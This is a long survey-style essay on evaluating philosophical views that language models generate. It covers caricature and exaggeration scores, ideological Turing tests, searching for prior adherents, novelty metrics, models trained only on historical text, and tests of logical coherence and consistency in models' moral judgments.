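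The first step was to check whether a program could tell the persona's comments from the ordinary person's. If it couldn't, there was no caricature. The second step placed each text on a scale running from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona. Writing $c$ for a text's average position on that scale, the exaggeration score is

$$\frac{c(\text{persona and topic}) - c(\text{topic only})}{c(\text{persona only}) - c(\text{topic only})}$$

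A comment scores 0 if it reads like anyone's comment on the topic, and 1 if it reads like what the persona says when given no topic. When asked for a non-binary person's comment on computers and electronics, GPT-4 wrote about identity and activism and said little about computers.

General topics produced more exaggeration than specific ones, and "Philosophy and Religion" was among the five most exaggerated topics. "What makes a life go well?" is a very general question, so a user who wants to avoid caricature could ask what a view implies for someone deciding whether to move in with an elderly parent.

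This method needs no human answers to compare with, so it could work for views no one holds, by checking whether a view's advice about pensions addresses pensions or only repeats the manifesto. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of agents, has since reused the method as a standard task. The method would miss some caricatures and wrongly flag some sincere answers. In the original study, the simulated women were enthusiastic about vacuum cleaners and still got low caricature scores, because the test does not look specifically for stereotypes. A Trappist monk might sincerely bring up God when asked about almost anything, and the test could mistake his answers for caricature.

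### Losing the qualifications

The format of a questionnaire can itself caricature a view. The small Llama model in Shi and Haupt's study sometimes answered that it favoured a combination of views. The questionnaire did not offer that option, so the researchers' software counted the answer as a failure. Failures rose from 6.1% of the model's answers before the extra training to 10.6% after it, and about two thirds of them were hedged answers of this kind. Some of these answers were probably evasive, but many thoughtful people would also answer "a combination".

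Summarizing a generated view, or ranking ten goods with one line for each, turns the view into a caricature by removing its conditions. A short version keeps the claim "solitude is better than company" but drops "for people who have already learned to be good company," because the condition takes up space and makes the view sound less distinctive. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani found a similar problem with scientific ideas, where models left important material behind in their notes. Readers can check for this loss by finding the draft's replies to the main objections and seeing whether the final version still supports them.

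### The assistant's own values

Developers train assistants to be helpful, honest and kind, and those traits can leak into views that do not share them. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked a range of leading models to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Model judges looked for lines that did not fit the character and gave each performance the score

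$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the total of the penalties (1 to 5 for each slip), $D_m$ is the largest single penalty and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks.

The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons like Jean Valjean, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains like Joffrey Baratheon. When models failed to portray cunning or deceit, they often substituted plain aggression, which turns a subtle villain into a caricature in the ordinary sense.

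The largest drop, 0.43 points, was for the egoists. This is worrying because egoism is also a serious philosophical position, and a search for new conceptions of the good should be able to consider related views. But the drop is fairly small, since a single extra slip of the mildest kind lowers a score by at least half a point. The study's egoists are also manipulative by definition, whereas a philosophical egoist could be honest, and the judges may have shared the actors' blind spots. Some leakage into accounts of selfish views seems likely, but these scores don't show how much.

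Leakage can also make a view too generous. In *Tastes without distinction* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek simulated respondents to an American survey about the arts, and the simulated respondents liked too many things. A conception of the good has to rank something low, but a model with this bias may write one in which every good matters and none ever gives way to another.

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) points out that a model's answers to questionnaires may be a poor guide to the positions it takes when it writes freely.

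### Views built to lose

A writer can also weaken a view so that a favoured one wins. Suppose a model introduces a new conception of the good by saying that hedonists chase comfort and ascetics despise it, while the new view combines the wisdom of both. The new view looks good mainly because its rivals look foolish. If the model is biased towards a conventional balanced life, it may instead make the new view look foolish. This is plausible because models strongly favoured the compromises GPT-5 wrote for moral dilemmas.

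The clearest evidence of this habit of caricature comes from people. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked 600 British participants to give reasons for both their own side and the other side on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit. Many put insults into the arguments they wrote for their opponents. One participant described vaccine refusers as idiots who expect to become magnetic. The researchers had to remove the insults so that raters could judge the arguments fairly.

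### The ideological Turing test

Brand and colleagues were testing an idea that the economist Bryan Caplan proposed on Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman had suggested that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't explain what liberals think. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to test this by joining a chat room with five liberal social scientists. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on who was the impostor, and Krugman would then do the same among libertarians. A perfect impostor would get about one vote in six.

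The voters must not know who the writers are. When the libertarian Ilya Somin tried writing liberal arguments on his blog, more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he attributed this partly to readers already knowing his politics.

Brand and colleagues did not tell their 1,200 raters which side had written each argument. A writer passed if real adherents agreed with the writer's arguments at least as much as with arguments from their own side. The study found a high level of mutual understanding on all three topics, but this standard is easy to meet, since a vegan will agree with "I care about animals" whoever wrote it.

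The test can't work for a view without adherents, because there are no genuine statements to hide the model's version among and nobody who can recognise a mistake. Another model could play the adherents, but if it caricatures believers as the models did in the philosophy study, it might accept a caricature.

### Rebuilding a little-known view

A possible substitute, so far only a proposal, is to test the model on a view that does have adherents but that it has probably read little about. A small religious community or a local philosophical society might do. The test would go like this:

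1. A few adherents write down their basic premises, leaving out what follows from them.
2. Researchers check that the model can't already describe the view, or choose one that people first wrote about after the model's training data ends.
3. The model works out the rest from the premises alone: how goods rank, what to do in ten everyday cases, and how to answer two objections.
4. Other adherents, who don't know which texts come from the model, mark the errors in its version and in versions by fellow members. They also say whether each error is an exaggeration, a missing qualification, an imported value or something else.

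The members' own texts are needed for comparison because believers disagree with each other. Suppose adherents reject 12 of the model's 40 claims and 4 of a fellow member's 40. Then about 8 of the model's 12 rejected claims go beyond ordinary disagreement.

 

If the same model generates a view that no one holds, a thoughtful follower of that view would probably strike out about a fifth of its claims. The 30% is based on only 40 claims, so chance could move it by about 14 points either way, and the test would need several communities.

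Knowing what kinds of errors the model makes would be as useful as knowing its error rate. If most were exaggerations, readers would know to distrust the boldest passages in the model's new views, and researchers could test which prompts reduce exaggeration.

The nearest existing evidence is *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, in which Asghari and Bialy asked seven models to apply John Rawls's and Robert Nozick's theories of justice to a world of sentient geometric shapes. One model's answers showed real understanding, while others' were confused or generic. The shapes kept the models from copying a standard example, but both theories are famous, so the training data contained far more about them than their premises.

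The proposed test has weaknesses. A community may hold a belief because its founder quarrelled with a neighbour, and no model could derive that belief from the community's premises. Adherents should therefore mark "we don't believe this" separately from "this doesn't follow". The test also measures whether a model is faithful to a view, and a faithful version can still be weaker than the best one available. Most small communities also share beliefs with larger ones. A model reconstructing the beliefs of an obscure Protestant sect can borrow from the rest of Protestantism, so it would probably make more errors on a view with no related tradition.

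## Finding out whether anyone already holds the view

A model can write a full and fair account of a view that someone already holds. A person has to search for earlier statements of the view, because the model may fail to identify its source when asked whether the view is new. Other people can check the search more easily if it follows a fixed procedure.

### A search in four steps

The searcher first reduces the view to its basic claims, leaving out its name, its examples and any terms the model coined for it. They then search for each claim separately and for the claims in combination, list the closest existing views, and write down exactly what the new view adds to them.

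One possible view is that a family's life, judged over several generations, goes only as well as the life of its least knowledgeable member. This view contains four claims, each of which resembles a fairly well-known one.

| Bare claim | Near relative | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| A family can have a life that goes well or badly | Traditions of ancestor worship | They don't make knowledge the measure |
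| Only knowledge is good in itself | Aristotle, who ranked contemplation highest | He thought other things were good too |
| A group does only as well as its worst-off member | Rawls's rule that inequalities must benefit the worst-off | Rawls was judging institutions, not lives |
| The right span to judge is several generations | Edmund Burke's partnership of the dead, the living and the unborn | Burke was writing about the state |

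The remaining part of the view, which applies a worst-member rule to knowledge within a family, is a modest addition. The reasons for the view need a separate search. If the least knowledgeable member matters because a swindler will target whoever knows least, the reasoning is similar to the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

A search for all four claims together will probably find nothing, but that is weak evidence, since no one holds most combinations of four claims. Searching for any three of the four is more useful. A view that shares three claims is closely related, and the fourth is then what the model has added.

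The searcher also has to guess how other people would have expressed the view. Someone who held it might have written about wisdom or learning, possibly in Arabic. Search tools built for science may not help much. The introduction to Himmelreich and Meyer's post *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* (2026) mentions one that seemed to have access to very little philosophy. The post itself presents PhilLit, an AI tool that surveys philosophical writing on a topic.

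Finding the family view in a pamphlet from 1650 would show that someone had thought of it before the model generated it, but not that anyone holds it today.

### Why the answer can only be "no known adherent"

Even a thorough search can't show that nobody holds a view. Many traditions about how to live have passed from parents to children without anyone writing them down, and most living people never publish what they believe. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, describes similar gaps in the historical record in the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*. People in 1800 had much practical knowledge that probably was never written down in a manual, and the surviving diaries and conversations of 1700 represent some groups much better than others.

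Even a large survey could miss a view that millions of people hold. Suppose researchers ask 10,000 people chosen at random whether they accept a view, and none of them does. If the true share of adherents is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 3 in 10,000. Among eight billion people, the view could therefore have about 2.4 million adherents.

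A model may also reproduce an obscure text without naming it, which makes it harder to tell whether a view is new. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) shows how readily models use existing answers. It gave them 40 mathematical research problems that already had solutions. Without web access, each model solved at most three under the standard procedure. With web access, each solved between 1 and 27, and 167 of the 181 solutions came from attempts that had fetched a page containing a solution.

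The researchers could see this because they had a record of what the models fetched. No such record exists for what a model read in training. Anyone generating new views should therefore log every page the model opens, or switch off web access. They can also give the bare claims to the model in a fresh conversation and ask who has held them. The model may name a source it left out when writing, but someone has to look the source up because models sometimes invent references.

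### What novelty scores measure

It would be convenient if a program could do the search and return a number. Several such scores exist, and the simplest ones count shared words. One that Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, tested compares the two-word sequences in a pair of texts. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sequences in the two texts, the score is

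$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 0 if the sets are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common.

A novelty score based on shared two-word sequences can rate a restatement of hedonism as twice as novel as its denial. "Pleasure is the only good" and "nothing but enjoyment has worth" make the same claim but share no two-word sequence, so the second sentence gets the maximum novelty score of 1. The first sentence and its denial, "pleasure is not the only good", share three of their six distinct sequences, so the denial scores only 0.5.

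*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tests several scores, including the Creativity Index, which compares a text with about 1.4 trillion tokens of web text. For each length from 5 to 12 words, the index calculates the share of the text's words that lie outside any copied sequence of at least that length, then adds up the eight shares. A text that never copies five words in a row gets the maximum score of 8, so a careful paraphrase of Epicurus would score as high as a new philosophy.

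Embedding distance, which is 1 minus the similarity of two embeddings, is better at spotting paraphrases because it compares meanings instead of words. But embeddings also reflect a text's subject and style. If a model presents hedonism as advice to beekeepers, the beekeeping content will increase the text's distance from Epicurus's writings. A sentence and its denial, however, often have similar embeddings. Similarity scores also don't clearly separate different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that metaphors expressing different ideas about time still got high similarity scores.

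Another score, perplexity, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model predicted each token only as well as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Strange phrasing raises perplexity whether or not the idea is strange.

These scores are still useful for finding candidates. A high similarity between a bare claim and a forgotten sermon gives the searcher a reason to read the sermon. A low similarity is much less informative, because the same idea may be in the archive but worded differently.

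### How the scores compare with people's ratings

Bao and colleagues ran the largest comparison of automatic scores with expert opinion. They started with 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each paper's research puzzle and background, and the researchers removed anything that revealed the authors' own hypotheses. They then had 26 language models propose hypotheses and sent each paper's authors five of these hypotheses to rate. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

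Three model judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web, followed the same instructions. Their ratings correlated with the scientists' ratings no higher than 0.35 on any dimension, so they explained at most about 12% of the variation. The judges mostly gave scores a little above the middle of the nine-point scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores increased the spread by only 0.33 points.

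The researchers also tested whether each method could pick the hypothesis that a scientist had rated as more novel in each of 5,000 pairs. Word overlap, embedding distance, perplexity and the other standard metrics were right about half the time, about the same as guessing. Model judges given both hypotheses at once were right 53% to 61% of the time, but their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question.

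A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did better, scoring 69% in biology and 64% in social science. These scores are respectable, since human reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time.

The metrics in this study were unlikely to measure novelty well, because they mainly compared each hypothesis with the background the model had read rather than with the rest of the literature. A hypothesis could be very unlike its background and still be twenty years old. The human ratings are also imperfect. Scientists rated a hypothesis as less novel the more it resembled their own, so their ratings partly measured distance from what they had already thought of. Readers' ratings of a conception of the good would have the same weakness, since a reader who has never heard of the Stoics may find Stoicism very novel.

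Tutone and colleagues found a similar mismatch in fiction. They collected 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by five language models, and 115 people rated them for creativity and ten related qualities. Most of the correlations between these ratings and seven automatic scores fell between −0.2 and 0.2. The correlation between the Creativity Index and the creativity ratings was 0.07. Each story had only about two ratings, so the human averages were noisy, which pulls correlations towards zero.

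The model judge in that study, Llama 3.3 70B, gave every machine-written story 5 out of 5 for originality, while the human readers gave those stories an average of 3.18 and the human-written ones 3.13. A judge that scores this way can't pick out the few original views among thousands of generated ones.

### Training a model on the past

With the cut-off test, researchers don't have to search the whole record. They train a model only on text from before anyone stated a particular doctrine, then see whether the model can produce it. If it can, and the training data contains no later text, the model has reached a view that was new at the time.

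Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, propose this test for science. A committee would choose a discovery, such as special relativity, and assemble the knowledge available before it. Historians would supply the questions that had puzzled the discoverers. The model could request the results of any experiment possible at the time, or give up. Benrimoh and colleagues keep to physics and mathematics because an answer in those fields can look different from the original and still be formally equivalent to it. They expect equivalence to be harder to show in other fields.

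Classical utilitarianism would make a good test case in ethics. Bentham published his version in 1789, so the model's training text would have to stop in 1788. The researchers could ask the model a question that concerned Bentham, such as how severely the law should punish theft, and why. To pass, the model would have to generate the claims that happiness consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, that everyone's happiness counts equally, and that the right laws and actions produce the most happiness overall. Only the first claim is about what makes a life go well, so a pass would be better evidence that models can invent theories of right action than that they can invent conceptions of the good.

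Nobody appears to have run this test, and the training data of most existing historical models ends far too late for it. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, mostly from the nineteenth century. The other English-language models they list have cut-offs of 1875 or later. The training data of all these models could include the work of Bentham and his successor John Stuart Mill. The models could still be tested on a later doctrine, such as the deep ecology that Arne Næss set out in 1973, which ties a person's own fulfilment to that of other living things.

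*Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a more promising model, trained on classical Chinese text with a cut-off of 1840. Its training data almost certainly doesn't include Bentham, but it may well include Mozi, who about 2,200 years before Bentham judged customs by whether they benefited everyone.

The closest work on moral history is *ProgressGym* (2024), which built a model for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first and compared their values. But all of them started from a modern Llama model, so even the thirteenth-century one had already been trained on text about utilitarianism. A simpler substitute is to tell a modern model that its memory ends in a certain year, a kind of prompt that *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tries to improve. That may be good enough for some historical questions, but a model told that its memory ends before Bentham has still been trained on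 his work.

The problem with models trained from scratch on old text is instead that they are weak. TypewriterLM answered 43% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model. Evans suggests that a modern model might need 50 trillion words of text, roughly a thousand times as many as TypewriterLM had, and far less survives from before 1789. If a model with a 1788 cutoff failed to invent utilitarianism, the most likely explanation would be that it couldn't reason well enough about anything. Evans proposes having a weak historical model paraphrase the old texts to create more training data, which would at least add no modern ideas.

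### Precursors and leaks

Even a clean cut-off would leave most of utilitarianism in the training data. Epicurus had already identified the good with pleasure, and Francis Hutcheson wrote in 1725 that the best action brings the greatest happiness to the greatest number. Bentham credited Claude Adrien Helvétius, whose *De l'esprit* appeared in 1758, as a decisive influence. A model could therefore assemble much of the doctrine from quotations.

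Moving the cut-off to 1724 would remove Hutcheson and Helvétius, but it would also remove a lot of text, which is already scarce. Much of Bentham's theory recombined earlier ideas, so it would be better to apply the four-step search to it and test only for what is left over, such as his list of seven properties by which to measure a pleasure or pain, including its intensity, duration and certainty.

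Text written after the cut-off can also leak into the training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with a 1930 cut-off that nevertheless picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old books often come with modern introductions and footnotes, and one such footnote about Bentham could spoil the test. Post-training is another source of modern influence, because Levine and colleagues used Claude to score talkie's answers. Luo and colleagues limited this problem by restricting the answers in their training examples almost entirely to words from the historical source passage.

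Researchers often check for leaks by measuring whether a model assigns lower probability to events after its cut-off. *Lüshi-1840* shows that this check is not conclusive, because probabilities also fell for later years in a model trained on a collection that included the test text.

Evans points out a subtler leak that no filter can remove, because what people preserve depends on what they later care about. For example, libraries may have kept and scanned more books that look like forerunners of utilitarianism because utilitarianism became famous.

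### Hints in the question and hindsight in the grading

The wording of the question can reveal the answer. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that the difficult part of Einstein's discovery was the leap to new assumptions, and the rest was deduction. If the prompt in the Bentham test included the assumptions that pleasure is the only good and that everyone counts equally, the model would have little left to work out. Benrimoh and colleagues would also rule out prompts that merely suggest an answer exists.

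Names can be hints too. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a model which of two theories was a reinterpretation of the kind Einstein gave to Lorentz's work. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% with the names replaced, when chance would give 50%. The paper concludes that the model behaved as though it was recalling history. But two of the five cases were made up, and accuracy on those also fell, from 83% to 25%, so the names probably contained clues of their own. In the Einstein case, the model was right every time even with the names replaced. Disguising a famous doctrine may therefore not stop a modern model from recognising it.

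Choosing what the model reads can also steer it. *Reconstruction* (2026) asks models to recover a paper's main idea using only an anonymised list of the works it cited. A similar test could give a model the books that Bentham read. But a selection that includes Helvétius, Hume and Beccaria already points towards utilitarianism, and someone in 1788 would have had to pick those books out from thousands of others.

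Graders who already know utilitarianism may be too quick to find it in the model's answers. If the model writes that good laws serve the happiness of the people, they may count that as utilitarianism, though plenty of earlier writers said the same without being utilitarians. The researchers should therefore decide which claims an answer must contain before they see any answers. They should also mix the model's answers with passages by minor authors of the 1780s and hide from the graders which is which. The model fails the test if the graders find utilitarianism as often in the minor authors' passages as in its answers.

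Graders can also be too strict by accepting only the doctrine they expect. Utilitarianism is a natural target because it succeeded, but a model whose training data ends in 1788 might produce a different, equally defensible doctrine that nobody then or since has held. The cut-off test would count that as a failure, even though the search is meant to find such views.

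## Testing whether a generated view is coherent

A view that no one is known to hold may prove incoherent when someone tries to apply it. A critic can test its coherence by looking for contradictions among its principles, checking for cycles in its ranking of lives, rewording a case to see whether the verdict changes, and comparing the principles with judgments about particular cases. Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that the view will pass the others.

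Here is an invented view to test: a life goes well to the extent that what the person cared for can continue without them. By this standard, a teacher whose pupils now teach has done well, as has a father whose children no longer need him, but an inventor whose machine nobody else understands has done badly.

Someone has to apply a view's principles to cases to work out its verdicts, and with thousands of generated views, models will do most of that work. When two verdicts clash, the fault may lie in the view or in the model that applied it, so it matters how consistent models' moral judgments are.

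### Contradictions among principles

Suppose the model adds that people with the best lives devote themselves to work nobody else could do. Both principles sound reasonable, but work that nobody else could do can't continue without the person who does it. Let $B(x)$ mean that $x$ is among the best lives, $C(x)$ that what the person cared for can continue without them, and $U(x)$ that the person's work was something nobody else could do. Then

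$$B(x)\to C(x),\qquad B(x)\to U(x),\qquad U(x)\to\neg C(x)$$

Any life among the best would need work that both can and can't continue, so no life is among the best. If the model's output also lists someone's life among the best, the view contradicts itself. Any two of the three statements are consistent with each other, so a reader who checks the principles one at a time can easily miss the problem.

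Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions of this kind in models' answers. They wrote four scenarios. In one, a dying mother with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, they wrote three questions each in the spirit of duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and put them to three small open models. With help from Gemini, human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what must be true and what may be true. The researchers then compared the three answers from each set in pairs.

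Their headline figure is a contradiction rate of up to 78%. That is 7 of 9 pairs, all from the dementia scenario under duty-based ethics. Adding up the paper's tables gives 9 conflicting pairs out of 36 for duty-based ethics, 7 of 36 for utilitarianism and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics, or about 18% overall. (The paper's own averages for utilitarianism and virtue ethics, 22% and 14%, are higher than its tables imply.)

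Even 18% is probably too high. One dementia question described the lie as violating the duty to tell the truth, and another described telling the truth as putting a rule above a vulnerable person. Both then asked whether "this" was morally correct, so the first asked about lying and the second about honesty. In one of the conflicts, Llama first wrote that the right choice depends on motivations and consequences, then that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. These answers are more vague than contradictory. A library scenario produced a clearer conflict. Llama endorsed sharing funds with the smaller branches, in wording that the researchers formalised as an obligation, but its next answer allowed that favouring the busy branches might be justifiable.

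The models in the study have 7 to 20 billion parameters, so a frontier model would probably do better. The method should also work on generated views, though the translation into logic needs care.

### What a proof checker can certify

Lean, a proof checker that mathematicians use, can do part of this work by checking every step of a proof written in its formal language. If someone encoded the three statements about the best lives, Lean could confirm that they leave no life among the best. To show that a set of principles is consistent, someone can describe a tiny imaginary world, perhaps with only two people, and prove in Lean that all the principles hold there. But merely failing to find a contradiction does not prove that the principles are consistent.

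Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author meant. The university lecture *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* calls this the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee. In the example, "work nobody else could do" might mean work that nobody else could carry on or could have begun. Nobody but J. R. R. Tolkien could have begun his stories of Middle-earth, but his son Christopher carried on the work of preparing them for publication. On the second reading, then, the third statement is false and the contradiction disappears. Lean would accept either version. This problem is worse in ethics than in mathematics, where people mostly agree on what the terms mean.

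A proof also doesn't test its premises. Lean would verify a valid argument from the premise that pain is the only good. Most arguments about how to live aren't strict proofs, either. For example, teachers often look back on their lives with satisfaction, which is some reason to think that teaching is part of a good life but doesn't prove it.

The Pensatura prototype sends only formalised arguments to Lean, so it assesses probabilities separately. According to Clay, it also keeps rival readings of a source and distinguishes improvements to an argument from what the author argued. Both features would suit generated views. The record could keep both readings of "work nobody else could do", each with its own consequences, and a repaired view would not silently replace the one the model proposed. Weinberg, who published Clay's post, is ambivalent about the project, partly because he doubts that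 philosophy is mainly about producing answers. That doubt has less force here, because whether two principles conflict can be answered once the reading is fixed.

### Rankings that run in a circle

A view can avoid contradiction and still rank lives in a circle. Suppose the model refines the invented view so that a life at least ten years longer than another is better, and otherwise the better life is the one that leaves behind more that can continue. Ana lives to 80 and leaves one project that can continue. Ben lives to 75 and leaves two, and Chloe lives to 70 and leaves three. Ben's life is better than Ana's and Chloe's is better than Ben's, but Ana's is better than Chloe's because she lived ten years longer.

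Most philosophers would see a circular ranking as a serious fault. A careers adviser who relied on this ranking of Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's lives could talk a client out of each path in turn and back to the first, charging a fee every time. Circles are easy to find once somebody has all the verdicts, because ten lives make only 45 pairs and a short program can check them at once.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on models' own judgments, though about which acts are worse, not which lives are better. They gave five models pairs of one-sentence stories and asked which was morally worse. The stories showed seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, which can be paired in 21 ways. The researchers used six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of answers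 across the five models. They read the probability that the model assigned to each answer, so they didn't have to ask repeatedly.

A single ranking fitted every pair in 36 of the 60 sets (60%) when the model had to favour the worse wrong at least half of the time. When it had to do so at least 90% of the time, only 8 sets passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.

A rate of 60% sounds poor, but a model that tossed a coin for each pair would avoid circles with a probability of only

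$$\frac{7!}{2^{21}} = \frac{5{,}040}{2{,}097{,}152} \approx 0.24\%$$

The models' answers therefore had a lot of order, but that order often changed from one time to the next. Swapping which story came first changed the ranking, or the pattern of circles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, physical harm fell from the worst wrong on Grok's list to the second least bad.

Averaging each model's 12 sets hid this, because four of the five models then seemed to have a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets it came from. If someone asks a model ten times to rank lives under a new view, averaging the results could likewise produce a neat ranking that the model never gave, so it is better to check each run separately.

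The researchers had to switch off step-by-step reasoning to read the probabilities, and they left out Claude models because Anthropic doesn't provide the probabilities. A model that first works out what the principles imply may well be steadier.

### The same case in other words

Rewording a case should not change the verdict if the new wording keeps everything that matters. Researchers disagree about how well models meet this standard. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine models in charge of simulated tasks where they had to choose between two defensible actions. In one task, an agent that monitors a factory detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. Each task came in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, and each model faced every combination 100 times. In the most extreme case, changing the wording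 while keeping the stakes the same changed how often a model took a particular action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points.

Other studies found much more stable judgments. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) collected 129,156 judgments of everyday dilemmas from four models. Surface rewording changed 7.5% of the verdicts, though 4% to 13% changed even when the same text was repeated. Retelling the story from another person's point of view changed 24.3%. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five frontier models gave the same verdict on at least 9 of 10 reworded pairs, with or without reasoning, though ten pairs are too few for a precise rate.

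These findings can be reconciled because the 99 points are the largest gap in a study of deliberately balanced dilemmas, while the 7.5% is an average over cases of all kinds. Van Nuenen also found that verdicts change most in ambiguous cases. Critics will mostly want to test a new view where it departs from common opinion, and those cases may also be ambiguous for a model, so the average probably understates how much its verdicts would change there.

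In a useful variation, Libert and colleagues raised the stakes step by step. A verdict may change once, but it shouldn't switch back and forth. Models did well, with only 5 of 27 scores below 0.9 out of 1. For the invented view, a tester could raise the number of pupils able to carry on a teacher's work from zero to five and check that the rating of the teacher's life never falls.

The tester can find out whether a changed verdict comes from the view or the model by giving the same model the same reworded cases under a familiar view, such as hedonism. If its verdicts change just as often, the model is inconsistent. If they change only under the new view, the principles are probably unclear. "Cared for", for example, can mean either valued or looked after. Someone who valued only mountains and the moon would have a nearly perfect life on the first meaning, since both will last without any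 help, but on the second meaning they would not count towards how good that person's life was.

The tester also has to decide which changes of wording are harmless, and that depends partly on the view being tested. Changing "a stranger" to "my cousin" makes no difference to the good on some views, but it matters a great deal on a view that puts family first.

Developers can train a model to pass this test without improving its judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order of the options changed a model's verdict in 6.6% of highly ambiguous cases after training, down from 14.3%. But the model still sided with whoever was telling the story 44.0% of the time, down from 45.3%. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt did better on both measures than the training did.

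### Principles and particular cases

The remaining test is whether the principles fit judgments about cases, and models have a mixed record on it. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a survey by the Australian research group MINT, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated abstract moral values and then judged concrete situations. The models' abstract ratings explained 1% to 10% of the variation in their concrete judgments, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Both models are old, and even people's ratings explained less than half of the variation, but the result suggests that a model can write one set of principles and judge by another.

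In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier step, noticing what matters in a case. They had six models and a group of lay people analyse 12 scenarios from published research, then asked 590 other people to compare the answers two at a time. The models matched or outperformed the lay people on all five skills tested, including spotting the morally relevant features, weighing them and drawing a conclusion.

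Morally relevant features are easy to find in published scenarios, because the writers have already removed irrelevant details and used words such as "steal" to point to what matters. The researchers therefore prepared 12 new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than the lay people at finding the relevant features, and the other three did about as well. Under the researchers' statistical model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would beat the human answer about 41% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash 45% and DeepSeek 47%.

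Those gaps are modest, and the comparison slightly favored the humans because the researchers had picked the best of several human answers to each scenario. Twelve professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment and did no better than the lay people, which may reflect either the philosophers' ability or the judges'. Newer models may have closed the gaps.

A model asked to test its own view will probably invent tidy cases that already highlight whatever is important under that view. For the invented view, it might describe a gardener who trains an apprentice before she dies. A real obituary would be a harder test. It might mention forty years of gardening, two marriages, a bad back, a love of crosswords and a quarrel with a sister, and the model would have to work out which of these the view applies to.

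### Reflective equilibrium

When a principle and a judgment conflict, one of them has to change, and logic alone doesn't determine which. A hedonist who would refuse to enter the experience machine can decide that contact with reality matters as well as pleasure, or can dismiss the reluctance as a prejudice. According to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, people resolve such conflicts in logic by giving up a rule if it licenses inferences they can't accept, and an inference if it breaks a rule they won't change. Rawls applied the idea to ethics and called the end state reflective equilibrium. Norman Daniels later argued for a wider version, in which principles and judgments must also fit background theories, such as theories about human psychology or the role of morality in society.

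Critics have complained that all this is too vague to guide anyone. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered by turning it into a program. Their model represents a topic as a fixed list of sentences, together with the logical links between them. A person starts with some commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and looks for a theory, which is a small set of principles that ties the commitments together. The model gives each combination of theory and commitments the score

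$$Z = a\,A + s\,S + f\,F$$

where the weights $a$, $s$ and $f$ add up to 1.

$A$ is for account, which measures how well the theory's consequences match the person's current commitments. It falls if the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something the person hasn't accepted. $S$ is for systematicity, which is high when a few principles have many consequences. $F$ is for faithfulness, which falls whenever the person drops or denies a commitment they started with, but not when they add new ones.

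The program picks the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that it always stops and that the score never goes down. In one of their small examples, the person starts with four commitments, one of which conflicts with another. A single principle can account for three of them, so the program keeps those three and drops the fourth. The program reached the highest possible score in 95% of 500 runs from random starting points.

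### A starting point that nobody has

The faithfulness score compares the final commitments with the ones a person began with, which is a problem for a view that no one holds. The problem lies in the method as well as the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines judgments as views that the person deliberating holds, and Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, likewise summarise the method as starting from your own initial views.

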